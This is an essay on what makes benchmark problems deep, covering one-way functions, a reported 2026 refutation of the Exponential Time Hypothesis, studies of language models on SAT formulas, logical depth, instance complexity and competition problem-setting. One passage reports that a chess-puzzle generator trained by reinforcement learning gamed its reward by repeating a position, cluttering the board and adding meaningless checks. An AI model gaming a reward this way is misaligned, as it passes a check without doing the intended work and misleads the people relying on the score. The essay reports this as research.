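In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described the general problem with a story about a schoolteacher who asks a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, hoping to keep them quiet for a while. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss sees that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and he answers 5,050 at once. To get revenge by humiliating Gauss, the teacher must set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the answer.

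A teacher needs hard problems with known solutions. In one of the possible worlds that Impagliazzo considered, a teacher could easily generate problems that even Gauss couldn't solve, but nobody could generate such problems together with their solutions.

The teacher needs a one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces the same output. The teacher picks x, computes f(x), writes it on the board and keeps x as the answer key.

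A good generator of planted problems is a one-way function. Its input is the list of coin tosses it uses, and its output is the finished problem. Anyone who could work back from the problem to a list of coin tosses that produces it could run the generator on that list and read off a planted answer. So if the problems are hard to solve, the generator must be hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method. Anyone who claims that a generator writes reliably hard problems with known answers is therefore relying on an unproved assumption about that generator.

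Multiplying two primes is the standard candidate. A teacher can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute and ask the class to factor 8,051. A pupil who tries the primes in order succeeds on the twenty-third. A cleverer one notices that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This shortcut works because the two primes are close together, which is unlikely if the teacher chooses long primes at random. If the primes are long enough, no published method for ordinary computers can factor their product in a reasonable time.

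Is such a puzzle deep? The problem is correct, clear and complete, and nothing in it is obscure. For moderate sizes, though, a standard method works, and success depends mainly on how much computing power the solver can afford. That makes the difficulty bulk. For very large sizes, a solver would need a new and much faster method, which would be a profound discovery if one exists. But the discovery would solve all the puzzles at once. A benchmark of a thousand such numbers would contain at most one idea between them, and until someone found it, every solver would score zero. The numbers would make good locks but a poor test of mathematical reasoning. (A formal measure called logical depth, based on computing time, is one attempt to define depth more exactly.)

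### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 25 years, many claims about the difficulty of problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it, explained in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* that they called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they were agnostic about whether it was true.

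It was false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that decides whether a formula with clauses of any fixed length is satisfiable, and even counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

For every c > 0, the exponent eventually falls below cn. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core of this refutation on October 16 with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

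The result changes what people can say about the worst case as formulas grow without limit. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume ETH or its stronger relative, so they no longer establish anything. One example, from Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is the problem of finding a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Fortnow stresses that the conclusions of these proofs may still be true, but they need other support. Vyas and Williams had argued that either random formulas at the threshold are not the hardest k-SAT formulas, or a hypothesis even stronger than ETH is false. That hypothesis is now known to be false, so their argument no longer supports any conclusion about the threshold.

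The algorithm doesn't make other NP-complete problems easy. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't rule out one-way functions, which require only that reversing the function takes more than polynomial time. The new running time is still far above any polynomial. Carenini's bounds on resolution proofs still hold because they assume no such hypothesis.

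For a benchmark builder, nothing practical has changed yet. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the unspecified constant ignored, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's own settings, the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Simpler versions might start to help on smaller inputs, but on a formula with 200 variables, OpenAI's version would be far slower than the backtracking programs of the 1990s.

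## Whether problems hard for search programs are hard for language models

A program that generates random formulas can control how hard they are for search programs. Search programs slow down at a density of about 4.27 clauses per variable, and adding variables slows them further. Nobody has to write or rate the problems, and a SAT program supplies the answer key. If language models also struggled with these formulas, a benchmark builder could set the difficulty by choosing a number. The experiments so far offer little evidence that they do, although few tested strong models.

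### Accuracy near the threshold

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues gave models random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables, often phrased as a restaurant order. Each variable is a dish, and each clause is a diner who is satisfied if the table orders a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model has to find an order that satisfies everyone or report that none exists.

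GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. The other five models also got worse as the density rose, but didn't recover at high densities. A year later, Hazra and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also scored about 10% near the threshold and did better on both sides of it. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was more accurate near the threshold than the other four were in the easy regions. Its written reasoning resembled a backtracking search, with mistakes such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

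These formulas have 10 variables, and so only 1,024 possible settings. On average, about 3 of those settings are solutions at density 4.3, compared with about 71 at density 2. A rough guess with a few repairs will therefore often work at low density. For every model except R1, accuracy rose with the number of solutions.

### Reading the answer from the density

The dip can occur without search. Suppose a program divides the number of clauses by the number of variables, then answers "satisfiable" if the result is below 4.27 and "unsatisfiable" if it is above. On large formulas, its answers are nearly always right far from the threshold and right about half the time close to it. Its accuracy therefore dips where a search program slows down, although it works without examining the contents of any clause. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may use a similar cue, taking a long formula as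 a sign that no solution exists.

Some of their other results are also hard to explain by the amount of search a problem requires. The models other than R1 did worse on 2-SAT near one clause per variable, where formulas stop having solutions but a program can still decide every formula quickly. R1 wrote longer responses as 3-SAT formulas became denser, and its responses stayed long well above the threshold, where a search program has less work to do.

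In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas, with 75 variables and densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of density, so they were nearly always right at 3.5, where almost every formula has a solution, and nearly always wrong from 5 upwards. Only GPT-5's answers followed the general trend in the correct answers, though they changed more gradually.

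To remove the density cue, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version made by a single edit, such as negating one literal or deleting one clause. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy on single formulas but zero on pairs, and guessing at random for each formula gives 25% on pairs.

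GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables. It can't have done that by using the density, which is almost identical within a pair, or by trying all 33 million settings of the variables. With 50 variables it scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its attempts in that run finished. Models not designed for extended reasoning typically scored below 20% on pairs with 25 or more variables, which is worse than guessing at random.

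GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables. This is some evidence that problems that are easy for programs are also easier for models, though 2-SAT clauses are also shorter, which may help. The drop on larger 3-SAT formulas is equally ambiguous, because doubling the number of variables at the same density makes the search longer but also doubles the number of clauses the model has to read and track.

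### Similar densities, different search costs

A clearer test needs formulas that look alike but differ in how much search they require. *Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) compared families of parity formulas with similar numbers of clauses and found that some were much harder for models than others. But the families also differed in length and number of variables. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, July 2026) matched the families more closely.

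A parity formula starts from a network. Each link gets a variable, and each point gets an XOR equation for the links that meet there. For a triangle with links a, b and c, the equations might be:

a ⊕ b = 1
b ⊕ c = 0
a ⊕ c = 0

Every link has two ends, so each variable appears in exactly two equations. Adding all the left-hand sides therefore gives 0, but the right-hand sides add up to 1, so the equations have no solution. The same argument works for any network if the right-hand sides contain an odd number of 1s. Verma rewrote such equations as ordinary clauses, which hides the pattern from a program that only searches.

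The shape of the network determines how long that search takes. One of Verma's networks was a ladder, two rails joined by rungs. A program can work along it from one end, because cutting between two rungs breaks only two links. The other was an expander, a randomly connected network in which each point has three links and any large group of points has many links to the rest. It has no narrow place to cut, so a program has to keep track of many links at once. Resolution proofs grow exponentially with the size of the network for expanders, but only polynomially for ladders.

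The two kinds of formula otherwise look similar. With 12 points, the expander gives 18 variables and 48 clauses, or 2.67 clauses per variable, and the ladder gives 16 variables and 40 clauses, or 2.5 per variable. No clause in either has more than three literals.

Verma first ran a SAT program called Glucose and counted its conflicts, the times it reached a contradiction and had to go back. At about 60 variables, it averaged 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The larger expanders were also harder for five other programs.

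Verma then asked three language models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whether each formula had a solution. Each model received 60 formulas of each kind shown here.

| Formulas | Median Glucose conflicts, about 60 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 2 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 43.5 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
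| Ladder | 117 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | 5,550 | 18% | 53% | 30% |

Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on ladders than on expanders, and Mistral was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate (before rounding). If the amount of search required determined accuracy, all three models would have done better on ladders. Over all three models, accuracy was only 1.7 points higher on ladders, a difference that could easily be chance. Among unsatisfiable formulas, accuracy was also slightly higher on those that were harder for Glucose to solve.

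Density doesn't explain the results either. The unsatisfiable random formulas have a density of 6, which should make them the easiest to recognise as unsatisfiable, yet Llama 4 and Mistral got almost all of them wrong. Llama 4 called nearly every random formula satisfiable, whether it was or not.

The result is weaker than the figure of 51 suggests. The models received formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy approached zero on larger ones. From 12 to 24 variables, Glucose ran into only about 3.5 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. A difference that small might not affect accuracy enough to show up clearly among the models' other errors.

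The models also had to give only a verdict of satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, so a model's score is how often it answered "unsatisfiable". Five of the six scores on these formulas are below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the sixth is barely above it. Results from a model without a working method can't show which formulas would be harder for a model that has one. None of the three models was among the strongest available, so the comparison still needs to be made on a model that can solve both kinds of formula reliably.

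Verma tested a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and measured how much it wrote. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the opposite of what search effort would predict. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it wrote slightly more on expanders, but the difference could be chance. It reached the 16,384-token limit on every unsatisfiable random formula for which it gave a verdict, although these were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose.

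### The same formula with different names

A model's accuracy may depend on how a formula is written. Verma tested this with formulas that describe an impossible task, such as giving each of four pigeons its own hole when there are only three holes. The shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Verma took five formulas in their standard form and made 15 new versions of each by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. This changes neither the correct answer nor the length of the shortest resolution proof.

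Llama 3.3 judged all five standard formulas correctly but only 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Llama 4 judged none of the standard formulas correctly and 6.7% of the shuffled versions, so its similar scores don't show that it understood the logic.

Llama 3.3 may have recognised the formulas' standard textbook form and reproduced the known answer, that they have no solution. Verma tested this with similar-looking formulas that do have solutions. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same density. This suggests that recognition had some effect, but a model relying on the pattern alone would have been wrong far more often. The experiment used only five original formulas, too few to establish how common the effect is.

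Zhang and colleagues found more consistency when they translated their 3-SAT formulas into problems about networks and about packing objects. Most models gave the same verdict on both versions more than 80% of the time. But a model that always answers "satisfiable" would give matching verdicts every time, so agreement alone is weak evidence of reasoning.

### Easy for programs, hard for models

Language models can also fail on problems that programs solve almost instantly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built 2-SAT formulas from chains of implications. The clause "not a or b" means that if a is true, b must be true. If one chain of such clauses leads from a to not a and another leads back, a can be neither true nor false. A program only has to follow the implications, which takes time roughly proportional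 to the number of clauses.

GPT-OSS-120B recognised 92% of these contradictions when the formulas had five clauses and 40% when they had 100. Of the seven models, the one that did best at 100 clauses fell from 100% to 77%. The same method works for any number of clauses, so the added difficulty comes from the formulas' length. A test builder who set hardness by search time would rate the 100-clause formulas as trivial.

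### Measuring difficulty in tokens

If search programs are a poor guide, a builder could measure how much a model has to write before it gets the answer. In November 2026, Wu, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Complexity*, proposed a measure of this kind. They let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut the reasoning off at various points from 1,000 tokens onwards, and ask for an answer each time. This gives a curve of accuracy against the number of tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. LLM Complexity is the share of the graph above the curve:

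complexity = 1 − (area under the curve / total area).

If a model never solves a type of problem with fewer than 4,000 tokens and always solves it with more, the type has a complexity of 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000 on a logarithmic scale. A type that the model always solves within 1,000 tokens has a complexity of 0, and one that it never solves within 16,000 has a complexity of 1.

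Wu and colleagues tested five models on 12 standard computing tasks, each with lists of 10 to 100 numbers or other items. They ranked the tasks for each model by a new measure of complexity, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.834 between pairs of models. Ranking the tasks by how much each model wrote gave 0.836, so the agreement isn't specific to the new measure.

The rankings had little to do with how long a program takes to do the tasks. To reach 50% accuracy on lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens for sorting, which is fast for a computer, than for subset sum, the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers that add up to a target. To sort 80 numbers, a model has to write all of them in the right order, and one misplaced number makes the answer wrong. A random list may have many subsets that add up to the target, so it isn't necessarily a hard case of subset sum. When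 Wu and colleagues looked for task properties that predicted the complexity rankings, the length of the required answer got about half the weight in every model, and computing time got between zero and a fifth.

They also measured 200 mathematics problems from DeepMath, a collection in which GPT-4o had rated each problem's difficulty using guidelines for mathematics competitions. The five models' rankings correlated with each other at about 0.5, but their correlations with GPT-4o's ratings ranged from −0.11 to 0.001. These near-zero correlations may simply mean that GPT-4o rated the problems badly. Its ratings are estimates of what people would find difficult and aren't based on people's attempts at the problems, so the correlations don't show that models and people find different mathematics hard.

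Like a pass rate of zero, a complexity score of 1 doesn't reveal why a model fails.

### What a hardness setting guarantees

A generator with a hardness setting can still guarantee a correct answer key. The six SAT programs that Verma ran agreed on whether each of 245 formulas had a solution. The setting can also guarantee that one family of formulas takes a specified class of programs longer to solve than another, once the formulas are large enough. To find out how the setting affects language models, a builder has to test them at several settings while keeping the formulas' size and density as constant as possible.

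Asking for a solution or a proof instead of a verdict also helps. Models have to write proofs in ProofGrid, a benchmark that Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) describe in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. A program checks every step, so a model can't score by guessing. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, while none of the 24 models tested could solve the hardest tasks. Models also wrote inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

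Arkoudas and Batzoglou left satisfiability problems out of ProofGrid because a model with the right tools can pass them to a SAT program. Hazra and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was close to 100% at every density when it only had to translate the restaurant orders into formulas for a SAT program. A hardness setting based on search is therefore of little use in a benchmark that allows such tools, unless the formulas are also too hard for the SAT program.

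Even if models without tools did find search-heavy formulas harder, most of the added difficulty would be bulk, because a harder formula mainly requires more backtracking. The expander formulas can be solved with one idea, which is to recover the equations and add them all up. A solver who sees this can show that a ladder or expander formula of any size is unsatisfiable by checking that the number of 1s on the right-hand side is odd. The number of conflicts differs by a factor of 51 between the two, but it is unrelated to how hard that idea is to find.

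## What it means for a problem to be deep

A deep problem is hard because solving it takes an idea, or a chain of reasoning, that no standard method supplies. Search time is a poor measure of depth, since a search program can fail on an expander formula that can be solved with a single idea. Computer scientists have defined more exact measures of how hard a single object or question is, and philosophers have tried to work out what mathematicians mean when they call a theorem deep.

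### Short programs that run for a long time

In 1988 the computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which builds on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that prints x.

Three strings each contain a million bits. The first is all zeros, and the second records a million tosses of a fair coin. The third comes from a large grid of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The grid starts from a small pattern, and the string records the states of a million cells after the rule has been applied a trillion times. For some rules, nobody knows how to get the result without working through the steps.

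| String | Shortest program | Its running time |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | short | short |
| A million coin tosses | about a million bits | short |
| The grid after a trillion steps | short | very long |

The program for the coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole record. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

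Of the three strings, only the coin tosses have high Kolmogorov complexity. Only the grid has high logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces the string. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) compares Kolmogorov complexity to the size of a compressed file and logical depth to the time it takes to decompress it. A short program can produce the binary digits of π, but it needs some time to do so.

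The running time of the single shortest program is a fragile measure, because a slightly longer program may be much faster. Bennett therefore considered several definitions, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes. One of them allows s extra bits:

depth of x at significance level s = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + s bits.

Suppose the shortest program for a string has 300 bits and takes 10¹² steps, while one with 310 bits takes 10⁶. The depth is then 10¹² at s = 5 and 10⁶ at s = 10. (Bennett settled on a similar definition, which uses the fastest program that can't itself be compressed by more than s bits.) A small change in s can greatly change the depth. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) describes an infinite sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable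 function for one choice of s values, but becomes computable when each value is raised by a single bit.

Logical depth separates structure from noise. A record of coin tosses holds a lot of information, but anyone who has the record can copy it out without thinking. Obscure trivia questions are similar, since they are hard only for people who don't know the fact.

But logical depth doesn't separate depth from bulk, because each of the trillion steps on the grid is easy, as is each step in factoring a number. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) mentions a relative version of the measure, in which the program is given a second string as input. Under this version, the prime factors of a very long number are deep relative to the number itself, unless there is a short, fast method for finding them.

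### Cases that nothing shorter than a stored answer can settle

Logical depth applies to strings, whereas a test problem is a question. *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991; journal version 1994) introduced instance complexity, a measure that applies to single cases of a yes-or-no question. It is unrelated to instance hardness, the average failure rate of a set of solvers.

Any single case is easy for a program that has the answer stored inside it, so running time alone can't make one case hard. Ko and colleagues therefore measure the length of the program. Let A be the set of cases where the answer is yes, and t a time limit that depends on the length of the input. The instance complexity of x, written icᵗ(x : A), is the length of the shortest program that

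- answers correctly whether x is in A
- never gives a wrong answer about any other case, though it may reply "don't know"
- finishes within the time limit on every input.

One such program stores a description of x and its answer, and outputs "don't know" for every other input. Its length is about Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within the time limit, so the instance complexity of x can never be much higher than Kᵗ(x). If it is close to Kᵗ(x), Ko and colleagues call x intrinsically hard, because no such program is much shorter than the one that stores the answer.

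Orponen, Ko, Schöning and Watanabe (1994), in *Instance Complexity*, proved that a question has a fast (polynomial-time) method exactly when a single constant limits the instance complexity of all its cases. If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no such limit. They also proved that the hardest questions programs can answer in exponential time have infinitely many intrinsically hard cases, and conjectured that the same holds for every question without a fast method. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, confirmed a version of this for the hardest exponential-time questions. But Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, refuted it in a setting without time limits by building a question that no program can answer for every case, although each case has an instance complexity far below the space needed to store it.

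High instance complexity doesn't show that an instance is interesting. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan show in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* that almost every instance of almost every exponential-time problem has nearly the highest possible instance complexity. Because the upper limit is Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within time t, the highest values belong to instances whose descriptions look random.

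### The chessboard with two corners missing

Cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the 62 squares that remain?

If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one dark square and one light square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

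The philosopher Max Black posed this puzzle in 1946. The argument is just as short for a board with a thousand squares on each side, but resolution proofs grow exponentially with the side of the board, and their length limits how fast most SAT programs can be. The puzzle is a good candidate for a deep problem of this size, if any exist, so it is a fair test of both measures.

A short answer can't be logically deep, however hard it is to find, because a short, fast program can print it. The answer here is "no", so its logical depth is very low. The same is true of the number of ways dominoes can cover the full board, which is 12,988,816. That number takes only 24 bits to write down, so a program that prints it is probably shorter than one that counts tilings.

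The measure works better if the output is the proof and the question is given as input, so that it doesn't count toward the program's length. Suppose the proof is 300 characters long, in a 30-character alphabet. A short program could try every possible text in order of length and stop at the first valid proof, which might take about 10⁴⁴³ attempts. Adding the hint "compare the numbers of dark and light squares" would make the program about 220 bits longer but could make it vastly faster. On this view, an idea is a small amount of information, like this hint, that saves a huge amount of search. If no shorter hint would work, the proof is extremely deep at significance levels below 220 bits and shallow above them.

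That description also fits a 45-character password. The password is a small amount of information that saves a locked-out user a huge search, but nobody would call it an idea. There is also no general way to calculate logical depth, and for texts this short, changing the programming language could alter the program lengths by hundreds of bits.

Instance complexity helps to explain the difference, because the colour argument settles many boards and a password opens only one lock. Of the 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard, 992 remove squares of the same colour, and the argument shows that dominoes can't cover the remaining squares in any of those cases.

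In the other 1,024 cases, where the missing squares have different colours, dominoes can always cover the rest of the board. A closed route can visit every square once, always moving to a neighbouring square, so the colours alternate along it. Removing a dark square and a light square leaves one or two stretches of the route, each with an even number of squares, and dominoes can cover each stretch from end to end. A program that compares the colours of the missing squares therefore solves all 2,016 cases, and it is much shorter than a list of the answers.

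This gives the board a low instance complexity, whereas a measure of depth should give it a high value. The value is low because a short rule exists, and it would be just as low if the rule had taken people centuries to find. Neither measure counts the work of discovering the best program, which a solver has to do.

Colouring is also not the only way to solve the problem. Covering a board with dominoes means pairing each dark square with a light neighbour, and fast, standard programs can find such pairings. A programmer who recognises this can work out whether dominoes can cover a board of any shape, without noticing how many squares of each colour it has. Whether the problem needs a new idea therefore depends on which methods the solver already knows.

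### What mathematicians mean by "deep"

Mathematicians often call results "deep" but seldom define the word. In 2015 the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* published a special issue on mathematical depth. One of its articles, *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* (Arana, 2014), examines what depth consists of in the case of a theorem that many mathematicians call deep.

The theorem is easiest to understand as a game in which you choose as many whole numbers between 1 and N as you can without including five that are equally spaced, such as 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that if N is large enough, you will lose by the time you have chosen 0.1% of the numbers. The same is true for any other percentage above zero and any other number of equally spaced terms.

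Arana considers four accounts of why Szemerédi's theorem is deep. The genetic account is based on who worked on the theorem, and at least four winners of the Fields Medal have worked on this one. Evidentialist accounts are based on the proof. The number theorist Daniel Shanks called a theorem deep if its proof takes a great deal of work, and Szemerédi's proof was so intricate that it came with a flow chart. Consequentialist accounts are based on what the theorem leads to. Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to show that the prime numbers contain equally spaced sequences of any length. On what Arana calls the cosmological account, a theorem is deep if it shows that there is a lot of order where its assumptions supply very little. In the game, the pattern appears even though the player can choose almost any numbers.

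Another article in the issue, Lange's *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015), argues that one proof can be deeper than another because it gives a deeper account of why the theorem holds. In the chessboard problem, for example, a program could try every arrangement of dominoes on the 8-by-8 board and find that none works, then do the same for the 10-by-10 board. Each search would prove its own result, but the two failures would look like a coincidence. The colour argument shows that both tilings are impossible for the same reason.

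### Whether depth is objective

Arana asks whether each account gives a notion of depth that is precise, stable over time and independent of human interests and limitations. None of them clearly does. A mathematician's reputation is a social fact. If somebody found an easy proof of Szemerédi's theorem, the theorem would no longer be deep by Shanks's standard. The importance of a theorem's consequences depends on what mathematicians care about, which can change. Results on conic sections, for example, once filled textbooks but now get little attention. The cosmological account might be objective if somebody could measure the order in a mathematical statement, but Arana doesn't know how to do that.

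Proofs get easier over time. It seemed deep to the ancient Greeks that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, but students now learn this theorem at school. G. H. Hardy called the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a given number, deep because its proof used the most powerful methods of the theory of functions. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved it without those methods. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, wonders whether this would have changed Hardy's mind, and adds that some people still find the older proof more interesting.

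*On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) concludes that depth is a property of the research people do on a theorem, not of the theorem itself, and can change as that research develops. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The proof was very difficult then, but logic students now meet it in their first year of graduate school. Cheng still counts the theorem as deep because of its influence, its many later consequences and the fields it connects.

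A test problem can't keep its depth in this way, because it measures what a solver can do now. If the solver already knows the idea, the problem tests only memory and application. The relative version of logical depth is similar, since a program can produce the proof at once if the free string includes the colour argument. A builder who calls a problem deep therefore needs to say which solvers it is deep for.

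### An attempt to measure surprise in chess

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure a related quality. They wanted puzzles with a single winning move that looks bad at first sight. Their main tool was the chess program Stockfish, which evaluates moves by searching ahead. They used a shallow search to approximate a player's intuition and a deep search to approximate a move's true value.

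They tried several ways of comparing the two, and the most useful was critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the move it ends up choosing. A puzzle is obvious if Stockfish picks the right move from the start, and counter-intuitive if it finds the move only after searching many moves ahead. Critical depth is a little like logical depth, but it measures the effort of one particular program instead of the running time of the shortest program.

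To set the weights, Feng and colleagues collected positions that people had labelled as counter-intuitive or not. They measured how well each formula ranked the counter-intuitive positions above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Critical depth alone scored 0.74 on a separate set of 41 positions, and adding a small penalty for moves that capture a piece gave the same score. A random order would score about 0.55 on average, so the formula captures part of what people mean by counter-intuitive, but far from all.

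Researchers trained a model on about 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Only 0.22% of the positions it generated had a single winning move and passed the test for counter-intuitiveness. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each position that passed both tests, and the rate rose to 2.5%. Among the Lichess puzzles, 2.1% pass both tests.

The model also found ways to collect the reward without writing better puzzles. It kept repeating one successful position, or filled the board with extra pieces. It also wrote positions in which the defender could give a series of meaningless checks, which made them artificially complicated for the chess program. The checks add moves to the search without adding an idea, but the formula still scores these positions as surprising. Feng and colleagues reduced these problems with filters for variety and realism.

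Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated, chosen with human help | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The puzzles chosen with human help got the highest ratings for creativity and the lowest for difficulty, although many of the gaps between sources are small compared with the spread of the ratings. The automatically chosen puzzles are better evidence of what the formula can do alone. They scored higher than the Lichess puzzles on all four ratings shown and lower than the book puzzles, most clearly on creativity and fun. But every puzzle in the study had already passed the two tests, so we can't tell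 from the ratings whether puzzles that pass are better than puzzles that fail.

On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty ratings and 0.02 with popularity. Feng and colleagues also cite Azlan Iqbal, who found that a measure of beauty in chess problems didn't rise with the time a program needed to solve them.

Three well-known chess writers reviewed the best of the generated puzzles for *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). They rarely agreed on favourites, but all three admired a position in which White offers both rooks at once and then moves the queen back to a corner. They also found some of the puzzles trivial, and said that the collection lacked the profundity of traditional endgame studies, positions that people compose for the elegance of their solutions. The formula rewards surprise, but a surprising move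 can have a fairly simple point.

### Marks of depth and their counterexamples

According to Cheng, five marks of a deep theorem had the widest support in the discussion around the 2015 issue. They are the first five rows of the table, and the other rows come from the measures above. Each counterexample has the mark in its row but isn't deep.

| Proposed mark | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| It connects fields that seem unrelated | A school exercise that uses coordinates to turn geometry into algebra |
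| Its proof uses concepts that the statement doesn't mention | An easy proof with an unnecessary calculation in complex numbers added |
| It finds order in chaos | Among any three whole numbers, two have an even sum |
| It explains or organises | The recurrence that explains why tilings of a narrow board follow the Fibonacci numbers |
| It transforms a field or opens a new one | The pigeonhole principle: if 13 letters go into 12 boxes, some box holds at least two |
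| Its solution is long, or long compared with its statement | Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers by hand |
| A short program needs a long time to produce the result | The first trillion digits of π |
| No method is much shorter than storing the answer | Whether a particular coin toss came up heads |
| A chess program finds the move only after a deep search | A position padded with meaningless checks |

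Deep results can also lack these marks. Szemerédi's own proof borrows no concepts from outside combinatorics, the field his theorem belongs to. Arana counts as deep two theorems about elliptic curves and modular forms, which are two kinds of object in number theory. Andrew Wiles is known for the result that every elliptic curve arises from a modular form, and an earlier theorem goes in the opposite direction. The two can't both lead from less order to more, so at least one of them is deep without finding order in chaos.

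Some marks of depth can't help a benchmark builder, even when they correctly identify deep problems. A new machine-written problem hasn't transformed a field or led to other results, and most good test problems never will. The builder can judge it only by its statement, its solutions, and what the intended solvers already know.

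## What competition problem-setters accept and reject

People who set mathematics and programming competitions have to judge new problems every year before anyone outside a small group has tried them. Several have written down their rules and the reasons for them.

Many of the clearest rules come from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, in which undergraduates from the United States and Canada attempt 12 problems in two three-hour sessions. Galvin (2019), in *Problem Solving in Math*, tells students that the problems are hard because each one needs a moment of ingenuity, not because they have many parts, involve long computations or require very advanced mathematics. In *Some Thoughts on Writing for the Putnam* (1994), Bruce Reznick, who helped write the exam in the 1980s, reproduces parts of a letter he sent to his fellow setters.

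### One idea, clearly stated

Reznick asked for problems that need one major insight instead of several minor ones, and that don't split into many cases, "so that we test perceptiveness, rather than stamina". He also disliked elaborate notation when deciphering it is a large part of the solution.

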